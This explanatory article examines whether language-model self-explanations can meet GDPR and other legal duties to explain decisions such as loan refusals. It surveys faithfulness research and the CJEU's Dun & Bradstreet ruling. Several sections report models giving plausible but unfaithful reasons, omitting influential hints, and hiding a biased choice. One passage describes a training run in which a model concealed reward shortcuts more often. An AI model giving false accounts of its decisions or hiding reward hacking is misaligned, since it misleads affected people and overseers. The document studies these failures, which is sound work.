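# Can explanations written by language models meet legal duties to explain decisions, in every language the law requires?

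## What is an LLM self-explanation, and what is a duty to explain?

An explanation duty is a legal obligation to tell a person (the "affected person") why, or how, an organisation reached a decision about them. Laws impose this duty for decisions such as refusing credit, rejecting a job application, cutting public benefits or closing an online account. Staff used to write the reasons or pick them from a list. Increasingly, organisations use a large language model (LLM) to write them. An LLM is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives.

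Sometimes the model that writes the explanation also made or recommended the decision. A self-explanation is free text in which an LLM states why it produced its output. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for the reasons that chatbots such as ChatGPT give along with their answers. Whether a self-explanation can meet a duty to explain depends on how the model produces it and on what the duty requires.

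### A refused loan in Brussels

Take an invented case. A Dutch-speaking resident of Brussels applies to a bank for a loan of 5,000 euros. The bank passes the file to an LLM, which works in English, refuses the loan and writes the refusal letter in French. The letter gives low income as the reason. Someone at the bank then tests that reason by changing the file and running the model again:

| Income in the file | Missed payments in the file | Outcome |
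|---|---|---|
| as declared | three | refused |
| raised | three | refused |
| as declared | none | granted |

An LLM can return different outputs, and different explanations, for an identical input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out. We assume here that repeated runs give the same results.

The applicant sees none of this. Someone on a modest wage will probably believe the letter, look for extra hours, apply again the next year and be refused again. A letter about the missed payments would have prompted a different response, perhaps checking whether the bank had recorded them correctly. The applicant may also not read French well enough to follow the letter, but that is a separate problem, because even a flawless Dutch translation would give the same wrong reason.

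### How a model produces a decision and then a reason

An LLM takes in a text, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, write this as t<sub>n+1</sub> = LLM(t<sub>0</sub>, …, t<sub>n</sub>). The procedure is the same when the text is a loan file. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, gave three open models 21 items of information on each past loan, such as annual income, loan amount and debt ratio. They asked each model to give, in a single reply, an estimated probability that the borrower would repay and a brief explanation of the estimate. The probability takes up a few tokens, and the explanation is the tokens that follow. A lender could turn the probability into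 a yes or a no by adding a cut-off.

The model computes the decision from the file, and then computes the explanation from the file and the decision. In training, a model first learns to continue text as people would, and then to give replies that people rate highly. Neither stage ordinarily checks a stated reason against the computation that produced the answer. Asking for a reason can also change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model to explain itself changes how accurately it predicts. A bank may therefore get different decisions on the same file depending on whether it also asks for reasons.

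Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that generating an explanation is just another run of the model. If that run has no access to information about the earlier one, such as the internal activations that led to the answer, its text cannot reflect that information. Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the reason in one prompt makes no difference, because the part of the reply that looks like an explanation is still not grounded in the mechanism that produced the answer.

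Nearly all LLMs are transformers, which generate each new token using internal values computed at earlier positions in the text, not only the words at those positions. Some trace of how the model reached its decision is therefore available when it writes its reason. Findings conflict on whether models use that trace to report on themselves.

Arithmetic gives a clear example of a stated reason that differs from the cause. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked inside its model Claude while it added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers suspect that the model learned to explain sums from human-written explanations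 but had to work out its own way to do them. However, when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, they found internal activity that matched the written steps. They also warn that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025), by contrast, reports that LLMs can accurately quantify how much weight they give to different attributes in certain choices, and that training improves this skill. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that the experiment had strong controls, but note that the models may be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing a decision as it happens. They also re-examined two other lines of evidence for introspection. When models had to predict labels derived from their own internal states, simple classifiers given only the input did just as well.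 When models had to detect tampering with their internal states, they often confused it with an unusual prompt.

"Cannot" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. A self-explanation may report the cause of a decision, but the way a model generates it does not ensure that it does, so a bank that relies on one has to check it by other means.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) suggest why a letter might wrongly give income as the reason for a decision. They asked small open models which way each item in a financial file would push the prediction, and compared the replies with the measured effect. From the mismatches they concluded that the replies probably followed the everyday associations of an item's name. Ordinary writing about loans links low income with refusal, so a model can give that reason whatever happened in the case at hand.

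### Who decides, and whose reasons the text gives

In the Brussels case, the model makes the decision and writes the explanation for it. The bank could have set this up differently, and the letter would then have explained something other than the model's own decision.

Suppose the model only recommends refusing credit, with reasons, and a credit officer decides. The model's text is still a self-explanation, but it explains the recommendation. The officer may refuse for the model's reason, for another reason, or because agreeing with the model is quicker. If the bank gives the applicant the model's text as its own reason, that explanation is accurate only if the text reflects what drove the recommendation and the officer relied on it. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that human deciders treat such text as a set of arguments to weigh, rather than as a record of how the model reached its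 view. This is sensible advice for the officer, but it doesn't help the applicant, who wants to know why the officer refused.

If a scorecard refuses the loan and the LLM only puts the refusal into words, the result is a narrated explanation, not a self-explanation. The LLM is describing another system, and anyone with access to that system can check the description. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives an example in which a lender's model turns down an applicant. SHAP, a standard method for estimating how far each input moved a model's output, assigns −0.35 to a credit score of 580, −0.25 to an income of $28,000, −0.15 to existing debt and +0.10 to length of employment. The LLM turns these figures into a paragraph that puts the credit score first. When the applicant asks what a higher income would have done, the LLM replies vaguely that it could help, depending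 on the other factors. It has little basis for a more specific answer, because the four figures do not show where the line between refusal and approval lies.

When an LLM explains another model's decision, its accuracy depends on the record it receives. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, distinguish an LLM that acts as a "translator" of a credit model's known reasons from one that has to infer them. The translators almost always kept the right factors, while the explanations from LLMs that had to infer the reasons mostly agreed poorly with the credit model. An LLM that sees only the file and the outcome of someone else's decision is thus in much the same position as one making up a reason for its own decision, except that a correct record exists and the bank could have supplied it.

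### Faithfulness, plausibility and counterfactuals

The Brussels letter is plausible but unfaithful. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how far it reflects what drove the output. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, define the terms in nearly the same way and argue that LLM training favours plausibility because it rewards text that people find coherent and helpful.

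Faithfulness and plausibility don't imply each other, and neither makes a decision good. If a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode and its letter gives the postcode as the reason, the explanation is faithful, but the decision may well be unlawful. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may impress a layperson while a doctor spots the flaw. A loan applicant can't examine the model or compare other people's files, so they have little besides plausibility to judge a letter by.

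A counterfactual can be used to test more than that. It is a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) made well known the example of a lender that refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. In general form, a system returned score p because certain variables had the values v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub>, …, and it would have returned p′ if they had had the values v<sub>1</sub>′, v<sub>2</sub>′, … and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, although several different counterfactuals may serve a person better than the smallest one, because people can change some facts about themselves and not others. Counterfactuals appeal to both lawyers and engineers because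 they require only the ability to run the model again, not an understanding of how it works inside.

A counterfactual written by an LLM can be false. Randl and colleagues had models label a film review as positive or negative, then asked for a version with as few changes as possible that would flip the label. When they fed these versions back in, many did flip the label, but each had to be checked separately. The bank's reruns in the Brussels case are this kind of check.

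They need careful reading, because a true reason can also fail the test. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for US public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home fit to live in. Either fact bars admission. An LLM's explanation of the refusal correctly cited the assets but not the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home. The explanation was faithful in what it cited, but it lacked what Arunkumar V calls recourse validity, which means that some change to the facts an explanation cites would reverse the decision.

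Low income in Brussels was not a reason of this sort, true but not enough. The third row of the table shows that the model granted the loan when the missed payments were removed and the income stayed as declared, so low income did not by itself prevent approval. It may still have lowered the model's estimate a little, but the refusal depended on the missed payments, which the letter left out.

### What a duty to explain can ask for

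Some duties to explain require general information about the logic of a system: what data it takes in, how it uses them, and how the result may affect the person. Others require the reasons behind a particular decision. Still others give the person ways to contest the decision, such as access to a human, a chance to give their side, or a review.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguished explanations of a system's functionality from explanations of a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Before scoring anyone, a credit bureau can describe the kinds of data it considers and what lenders do with the score. Only after scoring an applicant can it tell her the score, the data it used and how the data were weighted. If the scoring formula is simple and fully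 disclosed, applicants could work out their results in advance, so the two kinds of explanation differ little. An LLM that reads files has no such formula to publish, so even an accurate description of the system doesn't explain why an applicant got a particular result.

The three scholars argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required only the general kind of information. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since gone further. In February 2025, it held in case C-203/22 that a person facing an automated credit assessment is entitled to an explanation of how the decision about them was made, as Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* reported. The required content of that explanation depends on the GDPR's wording.

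Article 22(3) of the GDPR also covers contesting a decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), following the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, presents this as a right to be heard. Such a right is hard to use without knowing the true reason for the decision. For example, the Brussels applicant would rely on the letter and send in payslips.

A single provision often combines these demands. Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the credit assessment and its logic. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires an explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies to decisions that someone takes on the basis of the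 system's output, wording broad enough to cover a credit officer who follows the system's recommendation.

Duties to explain also differ in how much they require. In *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*, Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020) sorted the European rules for private companies into four levels, from least to most demanding. The first requires only the main factors. For example, an online marketplace must tell consumers the main parameters behind its rankings and their relative importance. The second requires every factor, as when Belgian insurance law makes insurers disclose the criteria they use to sort customers. The third requires an explanation of how the factors combined in a decision. The fourth requires the whole model, as when a financial regulator inspects a firm's trading algorithm. Public bodies have further duties. An administration must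 give all the factual and legal grounds of its decision, and a judge must also answer the parties' arguments.

The Brussels letter would fail a duty to give the reasons for the refusal, even at the least demanding level of depth, because it omits the main factor. The model's mistake about income would not affect a duty to give general information, which a bank can meet with a standard page that a person writes once and a lawyer checks.

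## How faithful are LLM self-explanations?

Nobody can directly check an LLM's explanation against the true reason for its decision, because the computation consists of billions of numbers and researchers can interpret only fragments of it. Most tests therefore involve changing the input and running the model again, as the Brussels bank did with the loan file. A researcher changes one detail, sees whether the decision changes, and compares the result with the explanation.

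Researchers test whether a model's explanations are faithful in four main ways. They plant a hint in the prompt, delete or change the evidence that an explanation cites, damage the model's written reasoning, or check whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's next decision. Nearly all of this work uses English text, and results in other languages can differ.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks again in a fresh session, adding a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and the model answers B. Nothing else changed, so the remark probably caused the switch. The model's explanation is unfaithful if it argues for B on the merits and leaves out the remark.

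Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they gave the model worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). Across 13 reasoning tasks, such hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the explanations hardly ever mentioned them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

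Because the researcher planted the hint and knows it affected the answer, a failure is solid evidence that the explanation left something out. A pass is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that mentions the hint may still omit everything else that mattered. The test also works only if the hint changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hints sway newer models less and less, which leaves few cases to score. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

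Scoring only the cases where the hint worked would let a model pass by mentioning everything. A refusal letter that listed all 21 items in a loan file would include the true reason but be useless. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a measure that prevents this. In their example, a model has to say why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model answers instead that Jordan wanted the credit, so a faithful explanation should mention that word.

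The score is the correlation, over many such pairs, between whether the inserted text changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions that text. It is 1 if explanations mention the text exactly when it changed the answer, and 0 if they always or never mention it. The two models in the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, initially scored close to 0. Both are small, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models.

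*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The paper takes answers that the hint test had marked as unfaithful and replaces the written reasoning with three dots. If the answer then changes, it depended at least partly on the reasoning. This is a fair point about the reasoning, but it would not help every applicant. A loan file can contain real hints, such as a branch employee's note that the customer seems unreliable. If that note tipped the decision, the applicant needs to hear about it, even if the reasons in the letter also played a part.

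### Deleting or changing the cited evidence

Researchers can also test an explanation by blanking out the phrase it names as the reason and running the model again. Randl and colleagues asked models for the most important phrase in a text, then masked the text a fifth at a time, starting with the parts the model had named. If the explanation is faithful, the answer should flip earlier than when the masking starts with the parts the model left out. The phrases matched what human annotators had marked as important but did not fully match what influenced the models' answers, so the explanations were more plausible than faithful.

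Raw scores on this test can mislead unless they are compared with the highest score possible. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked the 13-billion-parameter model Tulu-2 to label the sentiment of short texts and name the single most important word in each. Masking the word it named changed the label in only 13% of a sample of 1,000 texts. The researchers also masked every word in turn to find the most influential one, and masking that word changed the label in only 30% of the texts. In most of the texts, then, probably no single word decided the label, so the model could not have named one.

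Loan files can have the same feature. When either of two facts is enough for a refusal, as with the family that had both excess assets and a home, the test marks a true reason as false. The test can show only whether changing the cited fact alone would have changed the decision.

Another weakness of deletion is that it produces unnatural inputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models may still predict a sentiment after every word that carries sentiment has been removed, and that unnatural text can lead a model to refuse the task. A loan file with the income left blank does not represent an applicant with an ordinary income. Replacing the value with another realistic one, as the Brussels bank did, avoids part of this problem.

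*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested self-explanations on the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. A benefits agency does this when it matches a claimant to a debt record. The study found that the explanations were fluent and took little computation, but were relatively weak in faithfulness. The features that models listed as important agreed only to a limited extent with the changes they listed as sufficient to reverse the answer. Better prompts did not fully solve this. Methods that probe a model from the outside were substantially more reliable, though they needed far more computation.

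That study found that the self-explanations were sometimes less faithful when the model's answer was wrong. This is a particular problem for a duty to explain decisions, because the true reason can reveal a mistake. A claimant whom an agency has matched to a stranger's debt, for example, needs the true reason to discover the error.

### Corrupting the chain of thought

If a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes first, changing that reasoning should sometimes change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, reworded the reasoning, or replaced it with rows of dots.

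The results varied widely by task. On algebra problems, the model's answer with written reasoning differed from its answer without it more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the answers differed less than 10% of the time. The table shows four of the eight tasks. Its last column summarises the cutting experiment. A score of 0 would mean that cutting the reasoning never changed the answer, and higher scores mean that the answer depended more on the reasoning.

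| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Dependence on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Mixed exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The model's answers depended most on its written reasoning in tasks where it scored poorly without it. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved the score, so a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, perhaps because they could more often reach the answer without writing out the steps.

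In one of the other two experiments, rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so the model was not simply using the extra text as time for hidden calculation. In the other, rewording the reasoning made little difference, which counts against information being hidden in the phrasing.

These tests can show that an answer does not depend on the written reasoning, but they cannot show that the reasoning is complete. An answer may depend on every written step and also on something the steps leave out, such as the applicant's postcode. The tests also apply only to text that comes before the answer. In the credit experiment by AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, the model gave its probability before its explanation, so altering the explanation could not have changed the probability. The same is true of a refusal letter that a model writes after the decision has been made. Even when a lender's model reasons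 before it decides, the applicant usually receives the letter, not the reasoning, and somebody still has to check that the two agree.

### Predicting the model's next decision

Someone who believed the Brussels letter would expect the model to grant the loan after a pay rise, and would be wrong. A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do with a slightly different case. Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement:

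1. A model reads a description of a person, gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it.
2. The researchers pick another real record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. A second LLM, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer for the new record. It guesses once knowing only the original record and answer, and once having read the explanation too.
4. The first model answers for the new record, and the researchers count the correct guesses.

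The experiment covered 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and used 7,000 pairs of records and five predictors. The tasks resemble the decisions that explanation duties cover. One was to predict from a short profile whether an employee would soon leave, and another was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Explanations helped for every model. They raised the predictors' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because a predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, the researchers also calculated a normalised gain:

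normalised gain = (A<sub>with</sub> − A<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>without</sub>)

A is the share of correct guesses, with or without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of one third. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so even the best explanations left about two thirds of the wrong guesses uncorrected.

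Larger models do not reliably give better explanations. The gain rose with every step up in size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise with size in the Gemma 3 models, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest that very weak models explain themselves poorly and that size matters little once a model passes a modest level of ability.

Explanations might improve a predictor's accuracy simply because any sensible commentary on a file helps, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which gives some support to the more optimistic side of the dispute about introspection.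 But in every family, an outsider's explanation delivered roughly nine tenths of the benefit. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with an outsider's. A bank could therefore get most of the benefit from any capable model that sees the file and the outcome, without relying on a model's account of itself.

Mayne and colleagues also measured how often an explanation was highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that staying on course would kill the women,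 it chose to swerve.

The wider pattern does not suggest that models were hiding a bias, even though that example does. In the income task, explanations were more often highly misleading when the two records differed in education or occupation. Differences in sex, race or age did not affect the rate. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting into words how they used the most relevant facts. This is still a problem for lenders, because a refusal letter has to get those facts right.

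The study provides limited evidence about letters to real people. The predictors were LLMs, and a disappointed applicant may read an explanation quite differently. The answers were all yes or no, so the method does not yet cover decisions such as how much to lend.

### Do the tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. Many of these tests compare a model's output before and after a change to the input. This makes sense if the model is stable and treats similar inputs similarly, and if each part of the input contributes separately to the output. In their view, LLMs meet none of these conditions.

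If a refusal turns into an approval after someone raises the income, the income may have mattered, or the model's output may vary from run to run. One rerun isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. Small changes of form cause a similar problem, because removing a comma can sometimes change the output. The output may also depend largely on what the model learned in training and little on the applicant's file.

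To estimate how much this instability matters, Mayne and colleagues ran two open models repeatedly on the same questions and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always knew each model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this ceiling on normalised gain was 77.8%, while the model's explanations achieved 35.6%. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Instability therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100% in Qwen and about a seventh in Gemma. Unfaithful explanations are an obvious possible cause of the rest.

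Their study also avoids the complaint about artificial inputs, because it compares real records instead of files with parts missing. It does not measure how often a harmless change, such as a comma, flips the decision. To measure that, a tester would also have to make harmless changes to the wording.

These objections apply most strongly to tests that judge faithfulness from a single run on a text with parts removed, but they give no reason to trust the explanations more. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that when a decision stays the same without the facts given to explain it, this can be a sign that the explanation is unfaithful. They would like researchers to also judge explanations by whether people can act on them, but they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

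Instability matters to applicants as well as to researchers measuring it. If a model refuses the same application six times out of ten, a refusal is partly due to chance, and no list of factors in a letter would tell the applicant that.

### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training does not reward faithful explanations. A developer can try to train for them, but no shared set of correct explanations exists, because a word that determines one model's decision may have little effect on another's. The training examples therefore have to come from the behaviour of the model being trained.

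Doi and colleagues built such examples by masking. For each word w in a text x, they measured how far the model's probability for its own answer ŷ fell when they hid the word:

influence of w = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

They then trained the models to name the word that most influenced their answer, to blank out that word, or to replace it so that the answer would reverse. On the sentiment task, blanking out the word that the 13-billion-parameter model named changed its answer 14% of the time before training and 25.5% afterwards. When the model had to rewrite the text to reverse its own answer, its success rate rose from 30% to almost 60%. Training on one type of explanation also improved the others. Training on correct answers alone had no such effect, so the benefit came from the explanations. On a news-sorting task, however, the smaller of the two models became worse at naming the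 most influential word.

Cheah and colleagues trained models to predict whether an inserted phrase would change their answer. The models learned this well, with correlations between predicted and actual influence above 0.66. But when they then had to explain their answers, they failed to mention the phrases.

The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its explanation mentioned an influential phrase or left out one that had no influence. The faithfulness score rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on questions not used in training. If the phrase matters in half the cases and the two kinds of error are equally common, a score of 0.664 means that about 83 in 100 explanations correctly mention or omit the phrase. The researchers also looked for cheating, such as copying large parts of the question to mention everything, and found none.

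Training a model to disclose one kind of influence did little to help it disclose another. After training on random insertions, Llama 3.1 8B became a little better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion. Training on opinions did not help it disclose random insertions, and Qwen3 8B showed no transfer in either direction. This is a serious limit for a lender, because the influences it did not think to include in training are the ones most likely to be missing from a letter.

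Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. Google examined a small training run, separate from its production models, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts for earning the reward fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). A bank that marked down draft letters for containing embarrassing reasons could likewise end up with letters that mention those reasons less often, even though its decisions rely on them just as often.

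### From an average to one letter

If a lender sends 10,000 refusal letters a year and 7% of its model's explanations are highly misleading, a typical rate for the leading models that Mayne and colleagues tested, about 700 people will receive a highly misleading explanation. They could not tell this from the text of the letter. Some of the other explanations would also be wrong, because the 7% includes only those that fooled every predictor.

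The lender could not rely on the 7% either, because faithfulness depended heavily on the task. The normalised gain was 42.8% on diabetes predictions and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and task, the explanations did not help or made predictions worse. A lender would have to measure how faithful its own model's explanations are on its own files. The result would still be an average, and Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where every case has to be right.

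In early experiments, the same researchers found that explanations were more useful when the model expressed more confidence in its answer. A bank might therefore start by checking the letters for which the model expressed less confidence, but it could not assume that the explanations in the other letters were faithful.

The bank can test whether a letter gives the true reason by changing facts in that applicant's file and running the model again. In Brussels, two changed files were enough to show that the stated reason was false. If the model's decision varies between runs on the same file, the bank would have to run each version several times and compare how often the model refuses. This is easy for facts that the letter mentions, but much harder for facts it leaves out, because someone first has to think of changing them, as the bank did with the missed payments.

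## What does the GDPR require an explanation to contain?

The GDPR gives people a right to ask about automated decisions, and the bank's reply must meet the legal standard. The bank does not have to put reasons in the refusal letter itself. If the Brussels applicant asks how the bank reached its decision and receives the text about low income again, the lawfulness of that reply depends on a few GDPR provisions and on how the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted them in 2025.

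### Which provisions apply, and when

The duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how it uses personal data. In Brussels this is the bank. The leading judgment, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out the main provisions:

| Provision | When it applies | What the controller must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12(1) | Whenever it gives people the information below | Be concise, transparent and intelligible, in clear and plain language |
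| Article 13(2)(f) | When it collects data from the person | Disclose that it takes automated decisions, and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", their significance and their likely consequences |
| Article 14(2)(g) | When it gets the data elsewhere, for example from a credit bureau | Give the same information as under Article 13(2)(f) |
| Article 15(1)(h) | When the person asks | Give the same information, along with access to the person's data |
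| Article 22 | When it takes a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Have a permitted ground: a contract that makes the decision necessary, a law that authorises it, or the person's explicit consent |

Articles 13, 14 and 15 describe the information in the same words. A notice under Article 13 or 14 usually reaches people before any decision, but a request under Article 15 can follow a refusal. The bank then has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex.

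When a decision rests on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) adds safeguards: the person has the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, has a longer list of safeguards, which includes a right to "an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not create duties by themselves.

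### When a decision is solely automated

Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision covered by Article 22. The Brussels refusal is therefore covered too if the model alone made the decision.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan. It disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weighting secret. Before the ruling, lenders and credit bureaus could easily avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, because the bureau could argue that it only supplied a score and the lender could argue that its own staff decided.

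The same reasoning would probably cover a credit officer who nearly always follows an LLM's recommendation. That would extend *SCHUFA*, which concerned a score that one company passed to another. The European data protection authorities take a similar view in their guidelines, under which a token sign-off does not remove a decision from the scope of Article 22, and the human involved must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

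The Court did not set a percentage. A bank whose officers overturn only one recommendation in a thousand would struggle to show that the officers make the decisions. If the officers do assess each file themselves, Article 22(1) does not apply, and the GDPR does not clearly entitle the applicant to an explanation.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether these provisions give people a right to have an individual decision explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that they do not, because lawmakers mentioned the explanation only in recital 71, which is not binding, and left it out of Article 22(3). They also noted that Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14 and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests a general description that a controller could write before deciding anything.

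The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied, also in 2017, that information is meaningful only if people can use it, at least to exercise their rights under the GDPR.

The Court of Justice took a position close to that of Selbst and Powles. It began by comparing the wording of Article 15(1)(h) in different languages. The Dutch text refers to "useful" information and the Romanian text to "relevant" information, while the Spanish and Polish texts call it important. The English "meaningful" can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a controller cannot pick the least demanding one. For "logic", the Czech and Polish texts use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court used both terms to describe what a controller must explain.

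The Court then considered the purpose of the right in Article 15(1)(h). It reasoned that people cannot properly contest an automated decision, or give their view of it, unless they understand the reasons for it. It therefore read the provision in the light of recital 71 and found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and the result.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation, but the Court found the right to one in Article 15. This right is part of the right of access, so people have to ask for an explanation.

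### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a contract for 10 euros a month to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting".

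In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at the score. It held that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to justify withholding more. The ruling became final, but the company supplied nothing further. When CK asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the council refused, saying the company had already done enough.

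CK sued again, this time in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the data about CK that went into the factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company gave CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

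The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check these answers.

The court had good reason to want the company's account checked, because there were clear signs that it was untrue. The information CK received showed that her credit standing was very good, but she had actually been profiled as unable to afford 10 euros a month.

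In February 2022, the Viennese court referred questions to the Court of Justice. In question 3(a), it asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can determine from it whether it is accurate, that is, whether the decision was really based on what the controller told them. The Viennese court reasoned that otherwise any controller could give incorrect information and the right of access would be useless. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her first ruling.

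### The procedure and principles "actually applied"

The Court of Justice dealt with question 3(a) together with two others and did not answer it with a plain yes or no. It restated the issue as whether a person may demand an "exhaustive explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It answered that the controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to reach the result, leaving out the word "exhaustive". The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used.

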